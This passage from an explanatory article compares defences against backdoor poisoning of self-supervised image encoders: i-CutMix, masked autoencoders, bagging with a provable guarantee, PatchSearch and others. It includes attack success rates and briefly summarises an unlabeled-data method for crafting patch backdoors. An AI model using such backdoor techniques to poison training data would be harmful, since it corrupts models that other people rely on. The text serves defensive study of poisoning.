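| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 1% | 51.2 / 70.7 | 8.8 / 75.5 | 1.5 / 70.1 | 0.8 / 75.0 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2 / 50.0 | 2.5 / 55.4 | 0.8 / 49.7 | 0.6 / 55.3 |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0 / 66.5 | 7.4 / 67.0 | 0.7 / 66.4 | 0.5 / 66.8 |

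i-CutMix needs no second training run, so a provider worried about patches has little reason not to try it. It can't tell the provider whether anyone attacked the dataset, though, and PatchSearch produces a list of suspect images that a person can check.

The protection from i-CutMix depends on pasting in pieces of real pictures. With Rottweiler as the target, the attack succeeded about 29% of the time without i-CutMix and 5% with it. Pasting a black rectangle instead left the rate at 27%, and random noise left it at 30%. Tejankar and colleagues think that an encoder repeatedly trained on images containing pieces of other pictures learns to use the whole image and stops relying on any one small region. If so, there is little reason to expect the same protection against a ripple, which covers the whole image. Blurring is more useful against a ripple, since it removed much of CTRL's effect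 in earlier tests.

### Training without matching views

A provider could also choose a training task that doesn't match views. Jigsaw and RotNet barely learned the patch backdoor, but their features were too poor to be useful. The masked autoencoder (MAE) is a more viable option.

Tejankar and colleagues compared a poisoned MAE with a poisoned MoCo v3 encoder protected with PatchSearch and i-CutMix, after fine-tuning both. With 1% of the labels, MAE's accuracy was 65.7% and the attack succeeded about 2% of the time, while the protected MoCo v3 reached 78.2% accuracy with an attack success rate of 0.3%. With 10% of the labels, MAE reached 84.0% accuracy and MoCo v3 84.9%. Users with plenty of labels therefore lose little accuracy by choosing MAE for its resistance. Those with few labels, who gain most from a pre-trained encoder, would do better with a protected encoder that matches views.

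### Bagging and its guarantee

None of these defences guarantees that an attack will fail. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that can give such a guarantee, called bagging, against their PoisonedEncoder attack. They trained 100 small encoders on 500 random images each, built a classifier on each encoder, and let the classifiers vote. A few poisoned images can affect only some of the encoders, so the result of the vote provably stays the same if the winning margin is large enough. This holds for any test image, with or without a trigger.

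The chance that one encoder's sample contains no poison is

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^{500}$$

with m poisoned images in a dataset of N. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it is about 90% when m is 10 and falls to half when m is about 70, or 0.14% of the data. Beyond that, most encoders have seen at least one poisoned image, and the guarantee runs out even if all the clean ones agree.

PoisonedEncoder never succeeded against bagging in the experiments. But accuracy on STL-10 fell from about 71% to 43% with encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and from about 64% to 42% with those trained on Tiny-ImageNet, because 500 pictures are too few to train a good encoder. The user would also have to run 100 encoders on every image. Either drawback would lead most people to choose DINOv2 instead.

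### DINO, DINOv2 and the size of the tests

*How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* describes an attacker who has a copy of the dataset but no labels. The attacker uses an existing encoder to find a group of pictures that resemble each other and differ from the rest, then adds a patch to them. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the chosen pictures belonged to one class. With 0.6% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded between 50% and 74% of the time on four methods, including SimCLR and BYOL. The researchers report that it also worked well on DINO and MoCo v3.

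The main tests of the defences used MoCo, BYOL and SimCLR, so their effect on DINO's training is less certain. MoCo v3 with a ViT-B encoder is the closest match. The datasets were also small:

| Defence | Triggers it is meant for | Largest main test |
|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | Patches smaller than the main object | ImageNet-100, ViT-B |
| PoisonCAM | Patches | ImageNet-100, ViT-B |
| DIFT | Any trigger that makes embeddings cluster tightly | ImageNet-100, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels |
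| Localized cropping | Trigger and object in separate crops | 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 |
| i-CutMix | Patches | ImageNet-100, ViT-B |
| Bagging | Any, if there are few poisoned images | Tiny-ImageNet, 100,000 images |

DINOv2's training set is about 1,100 times the size of ImageNet-100. With PatchSearch's default setting of 1,000 clusters, each cluster would hold about 142,000 images, and PatchSearch would examine two images from each in the first round. If a cluster contained a few hundred poisoned images, PatchSearch would almost certainly miss them in that round. A provider would need many more clusters or a much longer search, but using more clusters might also split up the poisoned images.
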